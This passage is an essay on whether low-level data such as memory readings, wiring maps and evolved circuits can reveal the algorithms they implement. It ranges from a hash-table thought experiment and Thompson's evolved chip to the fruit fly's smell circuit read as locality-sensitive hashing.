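| DAN | 9, which is full, so 0 | 400 | 3 | 733 |

The address book is the same in both runs, but the two sets of occupied cells do not overlap. BOB and DAN collide in the first run but not in the second. The order of storage also matters, because if DAN had been stored before BOB in the first run, the two would have swapped cells. An investigator who mapped only which cells were in use would find no stable pattern. But the names would still appear as the same strings of bits, so by careful comparison the investigator could find that the same three items appear in different places from run to run.

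The problem is much easier for someone who knows this kind of hash function and lacks only the seed. Only the seed's last digit affects the slot, so there are ten possibilities to try, and just one puts ADA in slot 2. Real seeds have far too many possible values for that method, but an expert doesn't need the seed to recognise the structure. Benson-Tilsen conceded this in the comments under the dialogue. Someone who knew what to look for could spot the collisions and see when the table grew. When a hash table is nearly full, a program typically sets aside a longer row, recalculates every slot and moves everything across at once, which would show up as a distinctive burst of activity.

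In *All of Lorxus's Comments + Replies*, Benson-Tilsen was replying to Lorxus, a commenter who suggested that this might be a maximally hard problem for science because designers make hash functions as difficult as possible to run backwards. That is true of cryptographic hash functions, but the ones in ordinary hash tables mainly have to be fast and spread items evenly. In any case, Green only has to realise that the program calculates an item's position from its content, which is a much smaller discovery than how to run the function backwards.

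### Software that finds data structures in memory

Computer security researchers face a practical version of Green's problem. They often have to analyse a program without its symbol table, which links places in memory to the names its programmers gave them. Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos wrote in *Howard* that even the most advanced reverse-engineering tools were weak at recovering data structures from such programs. They ran the program in an emulator and tracked how it used memory, an approach they had introduced in *DDE*. This was much more accurate than earlier methods.

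Randomised addresses cause trouble in practice, as Red says they would. Finding variables in memory without symbols is still a significant challenge, according to the conference talk *Egg Hunting without Eggs* (2025). The usual methods are to scan for a distinctive value or to count from an address that has already leaked, and the talk proposes using the structure of the data itself. Contreras, Nanda and Singer do something similar in *Memery* for linked lists, where each entry contains the address of the next. Their software follows these chains of addresses through a program's memory and reliably detects lists and any loops within them. This works wherever the list is stored, because each entry still links to the next. But Contreras and colleagues already knew what a linked list was, and Green would not have known to follow the chains.

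Laika, which Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues describe in *Digging For Data Structures*, is the system that comes closest to working without the concept. They observed that almost all programs use data structures, so a snapshot of memory contains many copies of a fairly small number of templates. Laika recovers both the templates and the individual copies using unsupervised learning, which finds groupings in unlabelled data. This shows that statistical searching can find real structure in memory without a list of known structures. But Laika's designers designed it to look for repeated templates because they knew how people write programs. And a template such as "a number followed by two addresses" doesn't explain why a programmer would arrange data that way, which is most of what Green needs to learn.

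### Testing a concept and finding one

Red makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that the readings contain enough information to settle the answer eventually, but searching them is slow. Red accepts that studying brains "would of course work in the very long run", but compares it to a slow way to learn quantum mechanics: studying football in such detail, and with such a demand for accuracy, that one finally has to learn quantum mechanics.

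This rests on a distinction between evidence that confirms an idea and evidence that leads someone to it. General relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not, which helped persuade people that Einstein was right. Red argues that this doesn't make studying Mercury's orbit a good way to come up with general relativity. Steven Byrnes made the same point in the comments with Darwin's finches. Any competent biologist who understands evolution can use it to explain the birds' beaks, but working out evolution from the beaks took someone of Darwin's ability.

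Red attributes the slowness to which ideas an investigator throws away. Suppose Green keeps a new idea only if it soon improves predictions of what the memory cells will do. The correct idea in the example above is that a name's position depends on its letters. Green can't predict anything from this without also knowing how the machine encodes letters, where the row begins, what the seed is and what happens after a collision. A dull idea, such as that recently used cells tend to be used again, would improve the predictions immediately. Green could therefore discard the right idea several times while steadily getting better at prediction.

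This argument is persuasive against very impatient scientists, but most scientists are more patient. Byrnes described how researchers can alternate between theory and data. He spent a day reading about schizophrenia in 2021 and could make nothing of it. In 2022, when he had a better general theory of the brain, he spent another day reading, and this time he understood the material and used it to improve the theory. He added that the naturalists before Darwin had no good theory but still made Darwin's job easier by condensing a mass of observations into ideas such as species and life cycles. Benson-Tilsen did not dispute this and objected mainly to the pace, saying that such work might be among the best ways to understand minds within 300 years, but not within 30.

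Dmitry Vaintrob's *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* offers a larger counterexample. Vaintrob agrees with about half of the dialogue, but thinks people have already deciphered a thoroughly alien computer, physics, mostly by ordinary science. From 1900 to 1925, physicists built a theory of which orbits electrons could occupy. Everyone admitted that it made no sense, but it roughly fitted the measurements. Werner Heisenberg then got a much better theory by reinterpreting the old theory's tables of numbers. The concepts of quantum mechanics were about as unfamiliar as any could be, and people reached them by patching and refining bad ideas.

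Commenters replied that physics may be unusually easy because physicists can collect almost unlimited data and readily check a theory against it. Another reply quoted an essay by Jules Hedges on compositional systems, in which understanding the parts is enough to understand the whole. Hedges gives neurons as an example of the opposite, because researchers understand single neurons well and groups of them poorly. Red's own example of Michael Faraday suggests another difference. Faraday could move magnets and wires and feel the forces, so he was handling something close to the phenomenon he wanted to explain. Green wants to explain an arrangement of data but sees only the capacitors that hold it. Vaintrob's example therefore shows that data can lead people to entirely new concepts, but it is weaker evidence that people can find such concepts from data several levels below what they want to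 explain.

### Inventing the structure independently

The stronger claim is that Green would do better to leave the memory readings alone for a while and solve problems for which a hash table is useful. Blue first suggests looking for correlations, simulating candidate algorithms, combining ideas Green already has, asking other people, and practising on easier puzzles. Red rules out some of these and finds the others too general. Asking other people won't work for minds, for instance, because no expert has the answer yet.

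Red then gives a hint about a second computer, which runs an algorithm unknown to any human. No one ever deciphers this machine, yet by the year 3000 people will have a name for its algorithm, "J-trees". Blue eventually infers that people must have invented J-trees themselves because they were working with computers. The advice for Green is therefore to program a computer to do something useful.

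Advice as general as "do hard things" hardly narrows the search. At the other extreme, Blue suggests asking Green to apply a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates, checking each time whether the result is already known. That would lead Green almost straight to a hash table, but whoever set the exercise would already have to know that a hash table was the answer. Red prefers something in between, such as programming a computer to run a large business.

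People did acquire most of their data structures this way, so the claim is plausible for computers. But it assumes that different civilisations would find the same structures useful, which Red grants only "to some extent" and which may fail if their memories work by content instead of by address. It also assumes that a problem leads to one solution. Green might settle for handling the duplicates by keeping the earlier answers in a sorted list, which would be slower but would work. Only the memory readings could then show that the alien machine does something else. Problem-solving gives Green candidates, but low-level data are still needed to choose between them.

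### Prediction, experiment and understanding

Red uses a pocket calculator to separate prediction from understanding. Someone who studied a calculator closely and asked the right questions would come to understand addition. Someone else could simulate the calculator's physics accurately enough to predict the effect of pressing any key or cutting any wire, yet never form the concept of addition (apart from whatever addition they needed to write the simulator). The simulated games chip is a real example, since it reproduced every game without explaining any of them.

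Red proposes three other tests of whether Green understands hash tables:

- Green can build one from scratch, without looking at the memory readings.
- Green can use the idea elsewhere, for example to invent a structure for another purpose or to recognise a hash table that looks quite different.
- Green can teach it, so that a few paragraphs give someone else the ability to predict what the machine will do.

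A program trained to predict the next state of the memory could be highly accurate without enabling its owner to do any of these. Prediction can still help in finding concepts, because harder predictions favour models that contain them. In the example, an investigator could predict repeat searches by memorising that ADA is in cell 406. But they would need the rule to predict where a new name will go, and a new seed would make the memorised list useless. Even if a model contained the rule, someone would still have to extract it and understand it.

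Green could learn more from experiments than from prediction. People who decode unknown file formats, such as those of saved games, enter a known value, change it slightly and see which part of the file changes. Green could do the same with a keyboard, without ever having heard of a hash table. Entering ADA would fill cell 406, and searching for ADA later would make the machine read that cell. ADB would go to cell 407. After enough names, Green would probably suspect that the letters determine the cell. If Green also noticed that searches took no longer as the list grew, that would suggest why someone would store names this way.

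In the comments, Lorxus proposed a similar approach of triggering simple mathematical operations in the computer and looking for the matching activity. Benson-Tilsen called this an interesting strategy but a bad one for minds, because he thinks it corresponds to measuring how people perceive stimuli or parse sentences, which is useful but too far from the core of thinking. That may be so, but it is a different objection. The hash table is hard to find largely because the puzzle's rules forbid Green to use the machine, a restriction Red admits is artificial. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can show an animal a picture and stimulate its cells. The thought experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Red's. Passive recordings of low-level parts are a poor source of new concepts, but they can identify a structure the investigator already knows, and experiments can make up for some of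 what the investigator doesn't know.

### Studying minds by thinking about one's own

Red draws three morals from the puzzle. The first is the open-ended standard of understanding behind the three tests. The second is that data should come from the level at which the phenomenon exists. Reading and changing the code that manages memory is a far better way to learn about operating systems than watching capacitors, even if the capacitor data is complete. The third is that physical barriers matter less than they seem to. A person can see a calculator once, go away, learn to add while doing something else, and come back understanding much of what happens inside it.

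Red concludes from these that people should study minds by examining their own thinking. Red wants them to pay attention to how they think, but also to change it and observe the results, as someone might learn what a car part does by swapping it for another. Red expects this to be difficult, because much of the human mind hardly varies, and people tend not to notice what never changes.

Benson-Tilsen illustrates how to use introspective evidence with the example of an armchair philosopher who declares that space is necessarily infinite. The claim is worthless as physics, since the universe might curve back on itself, but it may be informative about the philosopher. Perhaps people form their idea of space by extending their experience of moving about, much as they get from counting to the idea of all the numbers. Benson-Tilsen doesn't insist that this account is correct. Introspection has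 supplied a hypothesis, and testing it would require other evidence, such as how children come to think about distance.

The argument from Green's example to introspection is also weaker than it looks. Green learns by writing programs, and a program that doesn't work fails visibly. The nearest equivalent for minds seems to be building one. Blue objects that if Green uses an automated search to find a working program, the program may contain a hash table and Green may learn nothing. Red agrees, but this is an objection to building things without understanding them. It doesn't show that introspection gives feedback as clear as a crashing program does.

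In another discussion, a commenter with the username faul_sname questioned the reliability of introspection: "my brain is a dirty lying liar that lies to me at every opportunity". Benson-Tilsen answered that this makes introspection difficult, but that introspection still provides feedback and differs little from making a rigorous philosophical argument. This answer works better for some kinds of thinking than for others. A person doing long division can list the steps, and someone else can check that they give the right result. But most people asked for the capital of France think of Paris without noticing any search. Even if they pay close attention, they can't tell whether their memory went through a list, calculated an address or did something with no equivalent in a computer. Similarly, the phone's owner can see that the app has found a name but not which data structure it used.

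## An adding machine and an evolved chip: whether a brain has software separate from its hardware

Green's puzzle was hard partly because the computer kept its hash table in memory, where no drawing of the machine would show it. Some machines that process information have no division between hardware and software. Steven Byrnes opens *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* with a mechanical adder, and says it makes no sense to ask which part is hardware and which is software.

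### A machine with no software

A common design for a mechanical adder uses marbles and a row of rockers. Each rocker stands for one binary digit and tilts left for 0 or right for 1. A marble that lands on a rocker tips it the other way. If the rocker goes from 0 to 1, the marble drops out of the machine. If it goes from 1 to 0, the marble rolls on to the rocker for the next higher digit. To add a number, the user drops a marble on each rocker where that number has a 1.

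Suppose the rockers read 011, which is three, and the user adds one by dropping a marble on the lowest rocker. The marble tips that rocker to 0, rolls to the second and tips it to 0, then rolls to the third and tips it to 1. The rockers now read 100, which is four. Each time the marble rolls on to the next rocker, it does the job of the carried digit in written addition.

Anyone who knew binary numbers and could work out where the marbles roll could tell from a drawing of this machine that it adds, though not which number the rockers held at a given moment. A reader who didn't know binary might notice only that, when marbles keep landing on the lowest rocker, each rocker tips half as often as the one before it. So the reader still has to supply a concept, as Green did, but the drawing shows the machine's whole procedure.

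In the comments, Byrnes adds the example of watches with the rules of the calendar built into their gears, which advance the date correctly for centuries, through short months and leap years. He thinks a programmable chip also runs one fixed algorithm, which reads another algorithm from memory and executes it. In the games console, the processor ran the fixed algorithm and the cartridge held the other.

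If a brain is like the adder, the main step of the phone analogy fails. A chess program doesn't change the phone's schematic, but learning chess changes the connections between a person's neurons, so a sufficiently detailed map made afterwards would be different. Byrnes regards such changes as part of the brain's algorithm, and compares them to a program changing the values of its variables. On that view, a map could still leave out some of what matters, as the phone's schematic leaves out the program. A map that showed which neurons connect, but not how strongly, would be like a drawing of the adder that left out the positions of the rockers. People can also follow instructions they have only just read, such as a recipe, and even a very good map of their connections might not show which instructions they were following.

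### Replacing 99.8% of a brain

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to answer the possible objection that his claim is empty because anything can count as an algorithm. About 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system deal directly with the physical world outside it. Most of these are the roughly 200 million cells of the retinas, and a much smaller number make muscles contract. Byrnes imagines removing the other 99.8% and connecting the rest by radio to an external computer. He claims that, with a fast enough computer and the right program, this person would be as competent as before and as likely to survive and have children.

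The same replacement would fail for a spleen or a kidney, because a computer can't filter blood or concentrate urine. One commenter replied that doctors already replace organs with artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps, so the brain doesn't seem especially replaceable. But those devices pump and filter, and Byrnes's test allows only a computer and a radio link. So the test identifies something distinctive about brains, if it would turn out as he expects. Nobody can run it, and people who think a brain's chemistry matters in ways no program could reproduce will expect a different result.

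Even if Byrnes is right about the result, the test doesn't identify the brain's algorithm, because any program with the right outputs would pass, whatever steps it used. Another commenter imagined a brain running a quantum algorithm that would take an ordinary computer 100,000 times as much work to imitate. A fast enough computer would still pass the test, though its procedure would be quite unlike the brain's. The commenter concluded that the test merely applies to brains the general thesis of computer science that one sufficiently powerful computer can do any information processing that another can.

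The same commenter complained that the post never defines "algorithm", and offered an awkward case. If someone ties a knot in a wire whose surface repels itself, the wire may work its way free. Its movements correspond to a list of steps for undoing the knot. Has the wire run an algorithm, or has it just come undone? Elsewhere in the comments, Byrnes defines an algorithm as "an information-processing task", something that a Turing machine could do. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules.)

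That definition combines two of Marr's levels. Finding a name in an address book is a task, while repeated halving and hashing are different algorithms for it. Byrnes's thought experiment supports a claim at Marr's top level, that most of the brain performs an information-processing task. It gives no reason to think that the brain does this by a procedure that people could write down and understand. His argument for that is a comparison with the eye. Evolution produced the eye without a theory of optics, but the eye works on the same principles as a camera, and understanding it requires both optics and biology. He expects algorithms to help explain the brain as optics helps explain the eye. The comparison is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on what researchers find in particular circuits.

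### Whether anything programs a brain

Romain Brette agrees that brains have no separate software, but concludes that "computer" and "algorithm" are the wrong words for them. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), he defines a computer as something programmable, and in his 2026 book he asks who or what could program a brain. A programmer changes a machine's settings at will to suit a goal. Brette argues that evolution doesn't do this, because it selects among random changes and because genes don't list the strengths of connections between neurons. Genes specify proteins and constrain how the brain grows. Learning does change the connections, but only according to its own rules. A cat can't program itself to play chess, even if an observer able to rewire its brain could make it play.

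The cat illustrates well how learning rules limit what a brain can become. People are a harder case for Brette, since they can learn chess from a book. In 2022 he accepted that an educated person following a list of instructions, such as those for long multiplication, might literally be a computer in a trivial sense. His later book denies that either a brain or a person could literally be a computer. The earlier position seems better, because someone who follows written instructions behaves differently when the instructions change.

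Brette was partly answering Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who had argued that the whole dispute is about what the word "computer" means. In computer science, they say, a computer is physical machinery that could in theory compute anything computable. Brains qualify, since a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, given enough time and memory. Outside computer science, people usually mean something like a laptop, which works through stored instructions in sequence, and brains aren't much like that. Richards and Lillicrap recommend that researchers say which meaning they intend and stop arguing.

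They also rely on the fact that artificial neural networks can compute any computable function. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple on-off model neurons can carry out any logical function. Brette objects that someone has to choose the right connections. By the same reasoning, he says, a heap of electronic components would be a computer, because someone could wire it up to compute anything. His objection works against the argument from neural networks but not against the argument from pencil and paper, since nobody has to rewire the person. The pencil-and-paper argument, though, is only about what people can do when they deliberately follow rules, and we can learn little from it about how their neurons recognise a face.

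Richards and Lillicrap are therefore right that much of the disagreement is about what words mean. Byrnes's commenters used a third definition, which Byrnes accepted in a footnote, calling the adder a computer and the phone a *programmable* computer. We can't determine from any of these definitions whether a brain's activity divides into steps.

Brette thinks a brain may not have software separate from its hardware. He uses a textbook definition of an algorithm as a sequence of computational steps that turn an input into an output, and adds that the steps must come from a finite set of elementary operations. The planets follow laws, but they don't move by carrying out operations. The governor that James Watt used on steam engines doesn't carry out operations either. As the engine speeds up, weights on a spinning shaft swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine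 again. All of this happens continuously and simultaneously. Brette applies the same reasoning to the standard model of how a neuron's voltage changes, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. A computer can simulate the model by calculating the voltage at one moment after another, but the neuron doesn't perform those calculations.

Byrnes replies to a similar objection that some algorithms use continuous quantities or randomness. Newton's method for solving equations, for instance, works with numbers that can take any value. But it still proceeds in steps, each improving on the previous guess, so the example doesn't address Brette's point about processes that have no steps.

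However, whether Brette is right may not matter much to someone trying to learn from a wiring diagram. A drawing of Watt's governor shows how it controls the engine's speed, whether or not anyone calls that an algorithm. The phone argument works only if a program is stored somewhere that the drawing leaves out, and Brette denies that brains have such a program. But if living tissue constantly rebuilds its own structure, as he stresses, a map of connections at one moment leaves out much of the process.

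Brette also objects to the word "computation". Neuroscientists say that the brain computes where a sound comes from. If they mean only that people can tell where sounds come from, the word adds nothing. If they mean that some pattern of activity *represents* the location, they have to explain what would make that representation right or wrong. An animal's behaviour can help. If a cat hears a mouse and pounces half a metre to the left of it, researchers can look for activity that matches where the cat pounced and not where the mouse was. They can't do this from a wiring diagram alone.

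### One gate, two functions

Even a complete drawing of a simple electronic device does not always show what the device computes. For example, a device with two inputs might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high stand for 1 and low for 0, but they can choose the reverse.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
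| low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| low | high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| high | low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| high | high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If high voltage means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. The same device is an OR gate if high voltage means 0, because the output is then 1 when either input is 1. An engineer who identifies a gate from a photograph of a chip therefore relies on a convention about which voltage means 1, as well as on the transistors.

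Relabelling matters less for larger structures. Suppose an electronic adder takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, of two binary digits each and gives a three-digit result. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns each input *n* into 3 − *n* and the result *r* into 7 − *r*. The circuit now adds 3 − *a* to 3 − *b* to get 6 − *a* − *b*, which the user reads as 7 − (6 − *a* − *b*), or *a* + *b* + 1, so one plus one comes out as three. An investigator with the wrong labels would be out by one but would still discover that the circuit adds.

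What the wires connect to can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose the two-input device controls a safe, each input goes high when someone turns its key, and a high output opens the door. Depending on the labelling, an engineer would say either that the door opens if both keys have turned or that it stays shut if either key has not, but both statements describe the same behaviour. In a brain, the neurons connected to eyes and muscles can serve the same purpose as the keys and the door. Knowing what light makes a cell fire, or which muscle it moves, gives an investigator a starting point for interpreting the cells in between, which would be much harder to do from a map without that information.

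Philosophers have spent more time on the opposite relation, multiple realisability, in which many structures perform one function. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of human brain state, because an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor extended the idea to other sciences in 1974. Coins, banknotes and cheques can all serve as payment although they have almost nothing physical in common, so an economist's laws about payments can't be laws about a particular material. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, gives the example of a mechanical cash register, an electronic calculator and a region of a human brain all adding the same numbers. She points out that the idea has a practical appeal for neuroscientists because it lets them experiment on a computer model instead of living tissue.

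Like Noë's appeal to Turing, multiple realisability is a problem only for inferring parts from function. The labelling problem affects inferring function from parts, and some philosophers have argued that it makes this hopeless. Putnam later claimed that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock also changes from moment to moment as its atoms move. If we label its conditions at the first and third moments "A" and those at the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained some pattern of molecular movements with the same structure as the word processor WordStar.

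David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that this matches only one sequence of events, whereas a machine running a program would also have done the right thing if its state or input had been different. An adder with three rockers can be in eight states, and a marble can land on any of the three rockers, so there are 24 cases to get right. The rock's labels cover only what it actually did. But Chalmers found that an object with a reliable clock and a way of recording its inputs could still meet this requirement for simple machines. He therefore also required the machine's state to consist of separate parts that affect each other in the way the program specifies. In the adder, the position of each rocker determines whether the next one receives a marble. Nothing suggests that a rock has parts related in this way.

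Chalmers's reply convincingly rebuts the claim that everything computes everything. A device can still meet his conditions for more than one computation, and he didn't claim otherwise. The two-input device, for example, meets them both as an AND gate and as an OR gate. An investigator with a wiring diagram and a rule for how the parts behave can therefore exclude nearly all possible computations, but choosing among the rest will often require knowing what the device is connected to.

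### A circuit that depended on one piece of silicon

An investigator can ignore most of the physics of both the gate and the adder, because all that matters is the difference between high and low, or the direction in which a rocker tilts. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit whose physics could not be ignored in this way. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit depends on settings loaded into its memory. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone that repeated 1,000 times a second from one that repeated about 10,000 times, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

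An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and allowed only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell responds within about five billionths of a second, and a single cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long. Many people told him it couldn't work.

He left the design to artificial evolution. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified a circuit. It loaded them into the real chip one at a time, played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave a higher score the more the average output voltage differed between the tones. For the next generation, it kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 by combining and slightly altering the better ones. Running 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

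In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output was usually high for one tone and low for the other, but the waveforms were very strange. Thompson said the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100.

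Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every wired path to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. He also fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm, until only 32 cells remained. Some of these had no wired path by which they could affect the output. One of them calculated a result that was not sent anywhere, yet holding that result constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, neither of which a netlist would include.

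The circuit was also sensitive to its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same settings into another part of the same chip, the best circuit scored about 7% lower. Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, report that it performed worse on a second chip that was supposed to be identical.

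Thompson and Paul Layzell tried to explain how the evolved circuit worked. They drew its cells as ordinary logic gates and found that whenever the input went high, the gates settled into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second and stayed there. The input stayed high for 50 or 500 millionths of a second, depending on the tone. The output was correct within 200 billionths of a second after the input went low again. So the circuit responded to how long the input had been high, even though they could measure no change in the circuit after the gates settled. They looked for hidden activity by monitoring internal signals and power use, and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found none.

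Unlike the simulated games processor, a simulation of Thompson's circuit never worked, and neither did a copy that he and Layzell built from separate chips. They also traced the circuit's evolution back to the first version that responded differently to the two tones. Its logic diagram was the same as that of its immediate predecessor, which did not distinguish them. The two circuits differed only in details such as where a cell's unused input came from, so the diagram could not have explained why one worked and the other didn't.

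They found that after a pulse ended, one part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and two other parts turned this brief difference into a steady output. They could not explain how the pulse's length affected the oscillation. An investigator could thus assign some functions to particular parts of the circuit, but couldn't explain it completely without the physics.

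### How far brains resemble Thompson's circuit

Thompson explained that human engineers don't produce such circuits because they break a design into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at larger scales. Chirimuuta argues that Marr's levels depend on the same habit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed that the levels match the stages of an engineer's work, which are deciding what a device should do, choosing a method, and building it. The levels suit machines because engineers made machines that way. A programmer who uses the language Python can ignore the chip's own instructions because other people have made sure that those details won't interfere.

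Chirimuuta traces the main argument for expecting this separation in a brain to Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers. A watchmaker who first assembles small, stable units is much more likely to finish a watch than one who must assemble all the pieces in one go. Simon inferred that evolution, too, could produce complex organisms only by combining units that were already stable, so organisms should consist of fairly independent parts. Chirimuuta doubts this, because evolved parts often take on a new function while keeping their old one, which ties together functions that an engineer would separate. She also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that the signalling inside and between cells, which keeps them alive, may also contribute to thought. In a computer, by contrast, engineers keep the parts that process information separate from those that supply power or hold the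 device together.

Her argument shows that nobody should assume a brain has separate levels, but not that brains lack them. She also accepts that scientists may need such simplifications because their minds are limited.

Byrnes used Thompson's circuit in an earlier post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He expects neurons to have dozens of minor ways of affecting each other, some of which evolution will have put to use, so parts of the brain may be practically impossible to explain in full. But he thinks people can still work out what useful thing a circuit does and write their own program to do it. This works for Thompson's task, since a short program could measure how long each pulse lasts and compare it with a threshold. That program would explain what the evolved circuit achieves, but not how those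 32 cells achieve it. Byrnes is much less confident about instincts, because a single instinct might help in 500 kinds of situation and do harm in 499 others, with no simple rule behind it.

Brains probably depend less on physical accidents than Thompson's circuit did. His circuits evolved on one corner of one chip, so nothing penalised a design that would fail elsewhere. Animals' genes have to build a working brain in each new body, from cells that are never quite the same and in conditions that vary. And because genes don't specify individual connections, as Brette observes, evolution can't easily preserve a design that needs one particular neuron to have one particular flaw. Thompson proposed making his circuits similarly robust by testing every design on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

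This reasoning applies only to differences between individuals. Evolved brains could still depend heavily on physical properties that all neurons of a given type share. The reasoning also applies less to what animals learn than to what they inherit. Learning adjusts a single brain and could come to rely on the peculiarities of its cells, just as Thompson's evolved circuit relied on those of its chip. If it does, one person's connection strengths would work badly among another person's neurons, even though both people had learned by the same rule.

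## The fruit fly's smell circuit read as a hashing scheme

Thompson and Layzell could not fully explain their evolved circuit without the physics of one piece of silicon. By contrast, Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) argued in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* that the fruit fly's smell circuit, which also evolved, runs a variant of a hashing method that programmers already used to search for similar images. Two later papers proposed data structures for the circuit's next stage.

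### From fifty receptor types to a hundred active cells

A fruit fly detects odours with about 50 types of receptor neuron, each sensitive to different chemicals. All the neurons of one type send their signals to the same small cluster of tissue, called a glomerulus, and projection neurons carry the signals onwards. At this stage the odour is represented by a list of about 50 numbers, one firing rate for each type.

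A stronger puff of an odour makes the receptor neurons fire faster. Inhibition in the glomeruli then scales the rates so that their average is nearly the same for all odours and concentrations. This normalisation stops the fly from confusing the strength of a smell with its identity.

The projection neurons connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, in a structure called the mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell adds up the firing rates of about six of the 50 types. The Kenyon cells all excite one large neuron, which inhibits them all in return, so only the most strongly driven 5% keep firing. These hundred or so cells are the odour's "tag". If sugar accompanies an odour, the connections from the tag's cells to certain output neurons change, and the fly later approaches that odour.

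Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha recognised that these steps, which others had already discovered, amounted to a hashing scheme. Physiologists had measured the normalisation and the inhibition. In 2013, Sophie Caron and colleagues had traced about half the inputs of one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and found no pattern in which types of input went together.

### Codes that keep similar odours together

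In locality-sensitive hashing, the more similar two items are, the more likely they are to get the same code or similar codes. A good hash function for an address book does the opposite and scatters similar names. That would suit a fly badly, because no two whiffs of a ripe fruit are identical, and the fly would have to learn about each one separately.

A toy circuit with five input types, A to E, shows how the fly's steps achieve this. It has ten Kenyon cells, one for each pair of inputs, and only the three most active cells keep firing. The rates below are invented, and normalisation makes each odour's rates add up to 20. The three cells that keep firing for each odour are in bold.

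| Inputs the cell adds | Banana (8, 6, 3, 2, 1) | Pear (7, 6, 4, 2, 1) | Vinegar (1, 2, 4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | **14** | **13** | 3 |
| A + C | **11** | **11** | 5 |
| A + D | **10** | 9 | 6 |
| A + E | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| B + C | 9 | **10** | 6 |
| B + D | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| B + E | 7 | 7 | **10** |
| C + D | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| C + E | 4 | 5 | **12** |
| D + E | 3 | 3 | **13** |

Banana and pear share two of their three active cells, while vinegar shares none with banana. If the fly learns to approach banana, three connections change. Two of them also affect its response to pear, and none affect its response to vinegar.

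The real circuit can't have a cell for every combination, since there are nearly 16 million ways to choose six types from 50. But Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha proved that random sums of this kind keep similar inputs close together.

The standard method also uses random sums, but it multiplies every input by a random number before adding. With five inputs, each sum takes five multiplications and five additions. If each cell in the fly's circuit has two inputs, its sum takes only two additions, so fifteen of these sums take as many operations as three standard ones. The standard method keeps its few sums as a short code, whereas the fly's circuit expands 50 numbers to 2,000 and keeps only the largest values.

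### Tests on images and words

Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha tested the fly's method on two collections of images, SIFT and MNIST (handwritten digits), and one of words, GloVe. They took 10,000 items from each and used 1,000 of them as queries. For each query, they compared the 200 items whose codes were most like the query's with the 200 items that were actually most similar to it. Their measure, mean average precision, is highest when a method ranks the true neighbours first.

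Replacing the standard method's sums with the fly's sparse ones cut the arithmetic to a twentieth without reducing precision. On SIFT, with codes of four active cells, choosing the most active cells gave 32.4% precision, while choosing four at random gave 17.7%. With more Kenyon cells, closer to the proportions in a real fly, the sparse method scored 44.8% on MNIST at the same code length, compared with 16.0% for the standard method.

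Senge (2026), in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, calculates that the larger fly network in that last comparison used about 98 times as many operations as the standard method. Senge reproduced the fly's advantage, by a factor of 3.1 on MNIST under a slightly different score, but found that the standard method did better on every dataset when both methods were allowed the same number of operations. The fly's method is better for a given number of active cells. That might be the comparison that matters to an animal, since neurons use energy when they fire, though none of these tests measured energy.

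The advantage was also largest for codes much shorter than the fly's, which has about a hundred active cells. On mixtures of real odours, Senge found that the fly's method was 1.7 times as good as the standard method with four active cells, but that the standard method overtook it somewhere between eight and sixteen. When the standard method had to reduce each sum to a single bit, which is perhaps a fairer comparison with cells that either fire or don't, the fly's method was 1.37 times as good with 92 active cells and 92 bits. It was slightly worse when both methods could store the same amount of information.

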